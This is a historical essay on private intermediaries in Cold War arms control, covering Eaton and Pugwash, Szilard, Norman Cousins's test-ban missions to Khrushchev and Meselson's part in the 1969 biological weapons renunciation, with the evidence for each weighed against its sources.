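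### The trouble with Eaton

Eaton paid for office work as well as travel and food. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff typed papers overnight, compiled the proceedings and posted them to heads of government. At the second conference they processed nearly 1,000 pages. Later they sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. When the organisers held a conference in 1959 without Eaton's money or office, Rotblat judged it less effective than the others, probably because it was badly organised.

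| Conference | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | Eaton |
| Lac Beauport, Quebec, March 1958 | Eaton |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | Mainly Austrian public funds; private donors gave $24,000 for American travel, of which Eaton gave $10,000 |
| Baden, near Vienna, July 1959 | Other sources, without Eaton |
| Pugwash, August 1959 | Eaton |

Eaton also pursued his own foreign policy. In May 1958 he told American television viewers that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than Hitler's had been. He sent Khrushchev the proceedings of the second conference and called the polite reply "full evidence that Russia wants to meet us half way". That September he visited Khrushchev in Moscow and wrote an article for the front page of *Pravda*. In May 1960 Khrushchev abandoned a summit in Paris after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. He kept his plane waiting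 for twenty minutes while he chatted with the Eatons in front of the cameras, then flew to East Berlin. In July Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize at Pugwash, before a crowd of about 5,000.

Eaton had no mandate for any of this, and a senator threatened him with the Logan Act. But the State Department had helped start it in 1955 by asking him to receive two visiting Soviet delegations. He showed one of them his prize cattle and remarked that it was better to trade bulls than bullets. During this period, the government was also building a secret nuclear shelter under a hotel that his railway owned.

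Eaton had interests in steel and railways and could expect to gain from the trade with the East that he promoted, but Sachse's detailed history of the quarrel records no Eastern deals. The scientists complained about his politics and his publicity, and Russell said he was interested only in himself, not in Pugwash. Whatever his motive, Eaton's assurances were poor evidence for an American official, because he would have vouched for Khrushchev regardless of what Khrushchev intended. Officials in Moscow might have believed unwelcome news from him because he was close to Khrushchev, but he mostly brought Americans good news about Moscow.

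In June 1960 the organisers spent much of a three-day meeting discussing how to loosen their ties with Eaton. They feared his influence with the press and officials too much to risk a formal break. The Soviet members thought the Americans were overreacting. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, pointed out that there would have been no meetings without Eaton, and Sachse thinks he was absolutely right. In September a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor set their agenda. He could attend future conferences as a guest but could not fund them.

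### What replaced the money

Eaton's reputation made him hard to replace. The Ford Foundation had turned the organisers down earlier in 1960, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying. The Americans wanted to drop the name Pugwash. In 1962 the organisers let each national group choose its own short form of a longer official title, and the Americans picked "Conferences on Science and World Affairs", but people kept saying Pugwash in everyday business.

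Much of the support that replaced Eaton's came from the host countries. Austrian public money had already paid for most of the 1958 conference, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences hosted the sixth, in Moscow, at the end of 1960. The British Foreign Office had at first dismissed the conferences as communist fronts, but it backed two in 1962, in Cambridge and London. It also tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what they said. The scientists no longer had to rely on a donor who talked too much, but they became more dependent on governments, whose influence was harder for outsiders to see. The organisers were also embarrassed by Eaton's links with Moscow, so they agreed to replace his assistant Royon as conference secretary with Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's interpreter, who worked for the KGB.

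### The charge that Moscow used the meetings

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences* (1961), a 143-page staff analysis, charged that communists had exploited the conferences. It devoted twelve pages to Eaton and also attacked Russell, but paid less attention to the scientists. The subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) deals with Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament.

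The charge had some substance. Soviet scientists could attend only if their leaders allowed or told them to, and Pavlichenko's presence affected what they said in the sessions. In March 1958, Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, against the wishes of his military and most of his weapons scientists, and he wanted respectable foreigners to praise the decision. Sachse thinks Khrushchev valued Eaton because an American capitalist's support might dispel the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front.

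The usual reply is that the meetings were useful because the Soviet participants were close to their leaders. A Soviet physicist who could speak freely but had no one in the Kremlin to listen to him could not have passed ideas on to the leadership. Rabinowitch wanted more Western participants with similar connections, including a strategist from the RAND Corporation and NATO's scientific adviser. The organisers postponed the Moscow conference twice in 1960, largely because too few well-connected Americans would come. Khrushchev complained that people only talked at Pugwash, while the American decision-makers and their advisers were elsewhere.

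This changed in Moscow that winter. Two of the Americans there, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, were about to become advisers to President Kennedy. The organisers had adopted a policy of "private but not secret", sending the proceedings to participants and heads of state but not to the press. The charge and the reply can both be true, since the access that let Moscow use the meetings for propaganda could also expose it to unwelcome arguments. The important question is whether any of those arguments had an effect.

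### Szilard, Khrushchev and the direct line

Szilard did not want to wait for a conference. He was a patient in a New York hospital in the autumn of 1960 when Khrushchev came to the United Nations. His correspondence with Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation (1960), whose vice-president William Foster was advising Richard Nixon's presidential campaign, includes Szilard's published account of his meeting with Khrushchev. Khrushchev's staff gave Szilard fifteen minutes, but the two men talked for two hours. Szilard began by saying that whoever won the American election would try to reach an understanding on the arms race. Khrushchev replied seriously that he believed this too.

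Szilard's biographer William Lanouette writes in *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* that Khrushchev also agreed to the idea of a direct line between Moscow and Washington to help prevent an accidental war. Szilard had brought him a razor and promised to send him blades as long as there was no war. Khrushchev replied that if war came he would stop shaving, and so would most other people.

Getting an American leader to listen was harder. Foster passed the gist to Nixon's chief of staff, and Szilard asked to see Nixon after the election. The letters between Hughes and Szilard (1960) show an assistant in Nixon's office promising to arrange something later. Szilard asked the assistant to telephone but not to leave a message, because the hospital did not reliably deliver messages. The office then put Szilard off until he returned from Moscow, but Nixon had lost the election by then.

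The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in 1963, but there is little reason to credit Szilard with it. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* dates the first unsuccessful proposal to 1958 or earlier. According to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, other promoters included the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, who pestered both presidential candidates about it in 1960. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the governments' minds. Time reported that some messages between the Kremlin and the White House had taken seven hours, and that Kennedy preferred a teleprinter to a telephone because a few heated words might start a war. Szilard may have made the proposal more familiar to Khrushchev, who agreed to it quickly after the crisis had shown the need.

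### Sealed stations for a test ban

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the talks on banning nuclear tests. On a distant seismograph, a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each country. The stations would need no foreign crew, and their seals would show whether the host had tampered with them. Experts could use the nearby recordings to identify more of the doubtful tremors, which would leave fewer to inspect on site.

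In December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. If he took the idea from the London meeting, he adopted it very quickly, but an American government panel had already recommended unmanned stations in 1959. Pugwash probably contributed the Soviet scientists' endorsement, which made it easier for Khrushchev to offer the stations without seeming to accept an American demand.

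Kennedy's negotiators wanted more inspections, and the 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal. It therefore left out the sealed stations, which had been discussed in the negotiations. Sachse believes contacts made through Pugwash, such as Wiesner's with the Soviet test-ban expert Yevgeny Fedorov, helped sustain the effort through the crises of the early 1960s. But she also cites the historian Paul Rubinson, who thinks scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped keep the logic of deterrence dominant and a complete test ban out of reach.

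### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

The most important idea Western scientists took to their Soviet colleagues was that missile defences could make both sides less safe. Soviet leaders in the mid-1960s, like most people, thought it obvious that a weapon that only shot down other weapons was harmless.

The argument against this depends on how a cautious rival would respond. Suppose a government thinks it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would get through. It needs 100 warheads if the other side has no defences, but 500 if the other side builds a defence that might stop 80% of them. If it builds 500 and the defence turns out to stop only 20%, 400 would get through, four times as many as if there had been no defence. These numbers are invented, but planners tend to assume the worst about an untested system, and extra warheads or decoys may cost less than the interceptors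 needed to stop them.

Scientists needed a place to discuss such arguments at length, and at the Moscow conference in 1960 the American strategist Donald Brennan had proposed a joint study group on arms control. The Soviet Academy accepted, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences applied to the Ford Foundation for the money, an early example of the foundation funding that became much more important after the Cold War. Foster, who by then ran the US government's arms control agency, was reluctant to endorse the project. In April 1962 Szilard wrote to him suggesting that he could leave the decision to the funders, saying that government endorsement would spoil the project's private character.

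In the same memo Szilard described a study he wanted to organise on how to keep the peace in a disarmed world. It would list several solutions and how each might fail, so that nobody could label any of them American or Russian. He thought the study would be useless unless the Russians could speak their minds. He was satisfied that they would if their government told them to, which is largely how Track Two talks with a dictatorship worked.

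A joint study group began to meet in 1964. That year, according to the American physicist Frank von Hippel in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that missile defences would not work against a determined opponent and would stimulate an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit them. Von Hippel writes that two of the Soviet scientists later helped to persuade their government. Lev Artsimovich ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Critics of Pugwash distrusted such well-connected participants, but this time they were taking an American argument to Moscow. Soviet leaders also had more reason to believe them than to believe an American, who might have wanted to keep Soviet cities undefended.

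The argument took years to win. In June 1967 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, made much the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it indignantly. But in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to defending two small areas.

### How strong the evidence is

Soviet scientists later broadly confirmed this account. In the 1980s a group within the Soviet Academy wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel then chaired. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, the group recalled that American physicists had played key roles in the late 1960s in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov (1989) claimed that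 Soviet scientists had then persuaded their political leaders to play down missile defence work in the 1970s and 1980s.

These witnesses knew the people involved, but they were scientists describing the influence of scientists. The Soviet group was also writing after President Reagan had revived missile defence, so it had a reason to remind Americans of their earlier arguments against it. The testimony is good evidence that American physicists changed the minds of Soviet physicists, but weaker evidence that the physicists changed the minds of Soviet leaders. Those leaders had also heard the argument from McNamara, and they had other reasons to want a treaty, since defences were expensive and worked badly and the United States was about to build its own.

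*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, is the fullest attempt to settle whether outsiders influenced Soviet policy. Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides to study Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concluded that outsiders were at times crucial, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged its leaders to choose moderate responses over hard-line ones. Physics Today's review found the argument powerful and noted that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

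Evangelista accepts that leaders had their own motives, but argues that the scientists made one option better understood and easier to defend inside the government. This is a narrower claim than the common one that Pugwash produced the treaty. It seems about right for the ABM case, since the argument reached Moscow through identifiable people several years before the policy changed. But Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to interview notes made while he was writing the book and included in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

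## 1962–1963: Norman Cousins carries messages on the nuclear test ban

Norman Cousins's two visits to Khrushchev are better documented than the scientists' conferences. Secretary of State Rusk wrote down what Cousins told him about the first visit, and a White House tape recorded President Kennedy and his advisers discussing the second a week before it took place. These records make it possible to compare what Cousins believed he had achieved with what the two governments were doing at the time.

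Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, a magazine about the arts and public affairs. After the bombing of Hiroshima, he wrote a long editorial arguing that only a world government could secure human survival, and in 1955 he brought 25 young women disfigured by the bombing to New York for surgery. In 1957 he helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, and wrote its first advertisement, which demanded an immediate end to nuclear tests. He was neither a scientist nor a diplomat, and he openly supported a test ban.

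### What the pope, Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (1986), Cousins explained how the Vatican came to choose him. In 1959 President Eisenhower had asked him to find out whether well-informed Americans and Russians could hold private talks. Eisenhower hoped they would find compromises to report to the diplomats. His request led to the Dartmouth Conferences, named after the college where the first one met.

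One of these meetings was starting in Andover, Massachusetts, in October 1962 when Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. The Americans offered to put their Soviet guests on the next plane home, but the guests stayed. By Cousins's account, the group then relayed a question from Pope John XXIII, who wanted to propose that the Soviet Union withdraw its ships and the United States lift the blockade. Khrushchev was willing. Kennedy thanked the pope but answered that the problem was the missiles already in Cuba.

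The Vatican knew that Cousins could get a message to Moscow, and asked him to seek permission to distribute Bibles and the release of Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop whom the Soviet authorities had held since the end of the war. According to Rusk's notes, which the U.S. State Department later published, the Vatican also told him to complain that Soviet propaganda had presented Vatican statements during the Cuban crisis as a move away from the West.

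Cousins saw Kennedy in November, before he left, and offered to carry a message for him too. Wittner writes that Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as an important step towards them. The mandate was narrow, since Cousins could vouch for Kennedy's intentions but had no terms to offer. Kennedy risked little, because Cousins was going to Moscow anyway and the pope's business explained the trip.

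Khrushchev's reasons for seeing Cousins are less certain. In the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* and others, the president and his brother Robert, the Attorney General, guess that Khrushchev thought Cousins was close to them. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was apparently not so sure. According to *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, Dobrynin told Robert Kennedy on 3 April that he had arranged the second visit, and asked what Cousins's relationship to the president was.

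### December in the Kremlin

The December meeting lasted more than three hours according to Wittner, though Rusk had the impression that it lasted two. Khrushchev talked about the failures of Soviet farming and about Stalin. He said Stalin had killed his own friends, whereas Lenin forgave his enemies. Khrushchev did not want to release Archbishop Slipyj, whom he accused of collaborating with the Nazis. When he asked why he should, Cousins replied that it would be the decent thing to do. After Cousins returned to the United States, Dobrynin telephoned him to ask where to deliver Slipyj. Slipyj's release is the clearest result of either trip, though the pope had requested it, not Kennedy.

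On the test ban, Khrushchev told Cousins that he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway" and wanted a treaty right away. Five days later, on 19 December, he wrote to Kennedy and accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which his government had been rejecting for a year. The two leaders had never stopped writing to each other after the missile crisis. Khrushchev's *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), for example, is dated 14 November. Wittner nevertheless describes the 19 December letter as their first direct communication since the crisis.

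The offer was not entirely new. Arthur Dean, then the chief American negotiator at the disarmament conference in Geneva, recalls in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, read him a memorandum from Khrushchev in early November, about five weeks before Cousins arrived. The memorandum allowed two or three inspections. If Dean's memory was right, Cousins may have encouraged Khrushchev to make the offer formally, but did not give him the idea.

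### Three inspections or eight

The two governments were arguing over how many unexplained tremors inspectors could visit each year. The Americans wanted to visit one in five. Soviet scientists counted about 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Washington was willing to cap inspections at 20 if the number of tremors reached 100.

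A simple calculation shows why the number of inspections might matter. Suppose that four of 60 unexplained tremors were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. They would catch at least one of the four about 60% of the time with 12 inspections, about 40% with seven, and only 19% with three. Dean also objected to the Soviet figure, telling Kuznetsov that three inspections would in practice mean one, because the Americans could never risk using up their quota and would argue endlessly over whether to use the rest.

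| Date | Inspections the United States wanted | Inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| After November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

Khrushchev believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four inspections, and he persuaded his colleagues in the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), dated 28 December and released in January, said that there had been "some misunderstanding" and that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Kennedy had hoped Khrushchev would match this cut in the American demand by raising his own figure. Each leader thought he had just made a large concession and was waiting for the other to respond. Also on 28 December, Dobrynin told the diplomat Averell Harriman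 over dinner that an agreement was now possible because the two sides differed only over the number of inspections, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*.

The misunderstanding probably began with the word "small". William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, gives the official version in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*. He says Dean told Kuznetsov on 30 October that the United States had in mind a small number of inspections, but didn't name a figure. At their next meeting, on 7 November, Dean said eight to ten, and a Soviet diplomat checked the figure with Dean's aide afterwards.

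The American accounts differ slightly. Dean recalled answering "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked in October whether two or three inspections would be enough. In Foster's account, Kuznetsov refused all inspections at both meetings. But in both accounts, the Soviet mission in New York had the correct figure six weeks before Khrushchev made his offer. The correction may never have reached him, or he may have preferred the earlier impression because it suited him.

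A second informal remark may have misled him too. A Soviet official named Zhukov, whom Khrushchev had asked Cousins to see, told Cousins that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said two or three inspections would be enough. This evidence is thirdhand, because Rusk wrote down what Cousins said Zhukov had claimed. It is believable, though, because Wiesner didn't think the exact number mattered. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), he recalls that most of his colleagues never expected to carry out a single inspection. They wanted the right to inspect mainly so that opponents of a treaty at home could not claim that the Russians were cheating undetected. If Wiesner saw inspections this way, he might easily have been casual about numbers in conversation.

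Khrushchev also mistakenly believed that the sealed seismic stations discussed at the Pugwash conference in London were a British proposal that Washington had accepted. Kennedy had to explain that the American scientists there spoke only for themselves. The mistake was natural because Soviet scientists needed permission to attend such meetings.

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who advised Kennedy on Soviet affairs, thought Khrushchev might have been sincere. In his *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5*, he suggests that the Soviet military may have accepted three inspections reluctantly, under pressure from Khrushchev, who "may really have believed" this would bring an agreement. If so, a higher American demand would have humiliated him in front of the people he had overruled. According to Wiesner, Khrushchev later told an American reporter that he had not dared go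 back to the Politburo for more inspections, because its members would have said Kennedy was playing him for a fool.

Official talks did not resolve the problem. American and Soviet negotiators met ten times in January 1963, with the British joining partway through, and exchanged lists of seismic stations. The State Department recounts that the Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January. By the spring the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003). Five would have left the two sides two inspections apart, but the Soviets did not raise their offer.

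### April on the Black Sea

Informal remarks had helped cause the quarrel, and Kennedy tried to resolve it through Cousins. On 12 March he spent 80 minutes alone with Cousins at the White House and asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the United States really wanted a treaty. He repeated this by telephone the day before Cousins left. Wittner adds that Rusk and other officials had stressed Cousins's importance as an intermediary. On the White House recording, however, Rusk says he told Cousins to go strictly as a private citizen. Kennedy could therefore use Cousins to reassure Khrushchev while the State Department remained free to disown him if the visit went badly.

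The recording is also some evidence that the administration was not relying on Cousins. On 3 April Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a paper of about 25 pages that was really a message from Khrushchev. In it Khrushchev refused to go above two or three inspections and accused the Americans of treating the Soviet Union as an inferior. Robert Kennedy found it so insulting that he handed it back. Two days later the president complained to his advisers that Khrushchev had no real contact with his administration. They discussed at length whether to send Rusk or Robert Kennedy to Moscow, perhaps with a tour of universities as cover. In the surviving parts of the discussion, nobody suggests using Cousins, who was about to see Khrushchev.

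Cousins met Khrushchev on 12 April at his Black Sea retreat. Cousins had brought his teenage daughters because somebody had told him they would put Khrushchev in a better mood. Khrushchev played badminton with Cousins and entertained the girls by disappearing inside a bear coat and popping his head out. But he was angry and suspicious about the test ban, and said Cousins sounded like a broken record about Kennedy's good faith. Cousins remembered packing his briefcase and saying he would have to go home and confess his failure to the president and to his own wife and daughters. Khrushchev told him to sit down and said he hadn't failed.

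Wittner writes that after six hours Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's explanation that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding", but said that the next move was up to Kennedy. Kennedy had used the same words in a private letter, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, which Thompson handed to Dobrynin on the afternoon of 11 April. It is unclear whether Khrushchev had seen the letter before he met Cousins, but Kennedy was making the same case through his own channel. He also offered in the letter to send a senior personal representative in May.

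Cousins was also a weak witness to Kennedy's sincerity. He had campaigned for a test ban for years and would have wanted Khrushchev to keep negotiating even if he privately doubted Kennedy. Kydd identified this problem with mediators who only want an agreement, and the remark about the broken record suggests that Khrushchev had noticed it. Still, Kennedy had already written of a misunderstanding in December, and Foster had publicly expressed regret for any misunderstanding in March, with no effect. Unlike a letter, Cousins could answer objections and describe his own recent talks with the president, so his persistence probably helped.

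Cousins's mediation did not soften the Soviet position for long, if at all. On 24 April the American and British ambassadors brought Khrushchev a new test ban proposal. Sources cited in NZPA-Reuter's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described his first reaction as "not encouraging".

### A different kind of speech

Cousins may have had more effect on Kennedy than on Khrushchev. Earlier in April, Robert Kennedy had compared the Soviet paper to the work of someone who had just arrived from Mars. Cousins could now report Khrushchev's explanation that he had talked his colleagues into three inspections, only to find the Americans asking for more. By Cousins's account, the president held his head and said he could understand exactly how Khrushchev felt. When Cousins passed on Khrushchev's complaint that his generals came to him with horror stories about American weapons whenever they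 wanted money, the president said his own generals told him the same thing.

Cousins then urged Kennedy to take "a breathtaking new approach toward the Russian people" and call for an end to the Cold War. He followed up in writing on 30 April, proposing what he called the most important single speech of Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy liked the idea and had Cousins discuss it with Theodore Sorensen, the president's chief speechwriter, who drew on a draft by Cousins.

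Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He argued that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and called for a fresh start on a test ban. He also announced that high-level talks would open in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that the State Department, left to itself, would never have proposed such a speech.

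Few cases of a private person's idea becoming policy are this well documented. Cousins's letter of 30 April survives in Sorensen's papers, and the speech followed six weeks later.

Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Cousins believed it reached Khrushchev just as he was deciding whether to reconcile with China or the United States. He recalled that the Soviet media did not mention the speech for three days, then printed it and broadcast it repeatedly. But Cousins had not spoken to Khrushchev again and was inferring the choice from the timing.

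On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which needed no inspectors. The Americans had suggested such a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so Kennedy's American University speech did not supply the terms of the treaty. Khrushchev had also agreed to receive the negotiators before Kennedy spoke. At most, the speech made Khrushchev more willing to accept an offer he had previously refused.

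### Ten days in Moscow and a vote in the Senate

Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow in July with instructions to get a treaty. Carl Kaysen, a White House official who went with him, told WGBH that the president did not want them to haggle over numbers. The delegation still hoped for a complete ban and had brought a seismologist, Frank Press. Press telephoned every Soviet geophysicist he knew, found none available, concluded that there would be no complete ban, and went home within two days.

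He was right. At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that he compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The misunderstanding Cousins had gone to the Black Sea to repair therefore made no difference to the final terms. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was, which suggests that he might have resisted inspections even if nobody had mentioned a small number of them.

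The negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the three countries' foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Wittner is wrong to say that Kennedy and Khrushchev signed it that day.

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. Cousins organised a Citizens Committee to campaign for the treaty, met congressional leaders and debated Edward Teller, its best-known scientific opponent, on television. Cousins recalled that letters to Congress had once run 15 to 1 against a test ban but later became almost even. Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who gave their support in return for a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy gave Cousins one of the original signed copies.

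### How much credit Cousins deserves

Wittner calls Cousins's part in the treaty critical. Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, goes further and says Cousins made the thaw between Kennedy and Khrushchev possible. The historian Allen Pietrobon (2016), who examined new documents and secret White House recordings, concludes more cautiously that Cousins played "only a small part in the larger effort" but intervened at a pivotal moment by softening Khrushchev and bringing fresh thinking to Kennedy.

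These three historians are not independent sources. Kuznick chaired the committee for Pietrobon's doctoral dissertation, *Peacemaker in the Cold War* (2016), and Wittner's quotations from the meetings with Khrushchev come from Cousins's own memoir. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and took part in the administration's test-ban discussions, had less reason to flatter Cousins, and he thought the April meeting "helped to make history".

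Other accounts explain the test ban without Cousins. Kimball and Boese do not mention him, and credit the missile crisis, public alarm about fallout, and Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves. Wiesner thought the crisis had made the risks of a test ban look trivial beside those of a real war. Time's *Cold War* reports that Western diplomats in 1963 named the Soviet quarrel with China as Khrushchev's main reason for wanting a treaty. Burr and Montford attribute the breakthrough to secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, followed by Kennedy's speech at American University.

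The missile crisis and the quarrel with China explain why both leaders wanted an agreement, but not why talks that were failing in April succeeded in July. Cousins's visit is one possible reason, and the official effort already under way is another. Kennedy and Macmillan were preparing their joint approach before Cousins reached the Black Sea, and sent it on 15 April (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963)). Harriman would probably have gone to Moscow without Cousins, and a limited ban would still have been the obvious way around the inspection problem.

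But Kennedy probably would not have given that speech in June without Cousins. Khrushchev praised it and changed his position three weeks later, though it is uncertain how much the speech influenced him, since he also had China to consider. Pietrobon's view that Cousins played a "small part" at an important moment fits this evidence better than larger claims about his influence. Cousins also had an advantage that Bohr lacked in 1944, because both leaders he was talking to already wanted an agreement.

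## 1969–1989: private scientists on biological weapons and nuclear inspection

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had to persuade only his own government to give up a weapon that its armed forces did not much want. In the summer of 1963 he took a temporary job at the US arms control agency, which assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he describes visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory, where a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows in which the Army made anthrax spores. The colonel said the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

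Meselson thought the low price of biological weapons was the best reason for the United States not to have them. Nuclear weapons cost so much that few countries could threaten America with them, and he thought it would be foolish to pioneer a substitute that almost anyone could afford.

On 30 April 1969 Meselson testified before a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later printed parts of his testimony as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He argued that germs take days to make anyone ill and cannot damage a missile, so a nuclear power that suffered a germ attack could still destroy the attacker. The United States did not need germs as a deterrent because it had nuclear weapons, and only countries without nuclear weapons stood to gain much from germs. Senator Stuart Symington objected that the victim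 might not know who was responsible. Meselson agreed that this made small attacks more realistic, but said an enemy planning a large one would have to consider that the Americans might guess correctly and would still have their whole arsenal.

### Lunch with Kissinger

Meselson's early papers for the arms control agency had little effect. Its director suggested that the White House take up the subject, but the White House replied that it was too busy. Meselson had more success with Henry Kissinger, whose Harvard office was next to the biological laboratories. By Meselson's account, they ate lunch at the same place, and he once drove Kissinger around at a Pugwash meeting in Europe. After Richard Nixon won the 1968 election and named Kissinger his national security adviser, the two men met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson promised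 to write him some papers.

Meselson and Kissinger may have been less close than the *New York Times* reported. It called Meselson a close friend and neighbour of Kissinger's. Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he would be glad if this were true, but he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. He was apologising for any embarrassment, so he had a reason to play down the friendship. Either way, he knew Kissinger well enough to get his papers read.

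The Meselson Archive's *1969*, an index of his letters from that year, shows how he used this access. In January he declined a post in the new administration, which left him free to lobby Congress and the newspapers. He sent Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger thanked him for it in June. Meselson says Kissinger passed the book to Nixon and told him it had made a big impression.

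### How the 1969 review reached its answer

The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists an April 1969 memorandum in which Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Kissinger for an immediate study of the programmes. Kissinger then recommended one to Nixon. Meselson also testified in April, but he did not start the government's review.

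Meselson got into the review through a one-day conference near Boston on 25 July, which he chaired with the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The 29 participants included Michael Guhin, who worked on the subject for Kissinger at the National Security Council. Five days later Guhin wrote that he had approval for Meselson to send a paper on the Geneva Protocol and would like it within three weeks (National Security Council (1969)). The United States had signed the Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war, but had never ratified it.

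Slater, president of the Salk Institute, which had co-sponsored the conference, sent Kissinger a summary in August (Slater, 1969). It included a proposal by James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States give up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. Kissinger answered that the government was well into its study and would consider the group's suggestions.

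In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969), Meselson explained what the United States would lose by ratifying. A light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people over several thousand square miles, but American nuclear weapons could already destroy populations. He acknowledged one case in which Americans might want to use germs first, to disable enemy troops who had trapped a large American force. Even then, the germs might kill too many people or disable too few, and he thought a firm rule against all germ weapons would be worth more in the long run.

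On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered existing stocks destroyed. He also promised that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, and that he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. Meselson spoke to Kissinger by telephone that evening and asked whether his paper had helped. According to a record of the call, now filed with Slater's letter, Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together. He added that doing it quietly had made it hard for opponents to mobilise.

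Kissinger's praise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was for the paper's political value rather than its reasoning, and he had a motive for being gracious. In the same call he complained that liberals criticised the White House for not going further whenever it made a difficult move. A few days later his staff compiled a list of congratulations from scientists and scholars for Nixon to read, including Meselson's.

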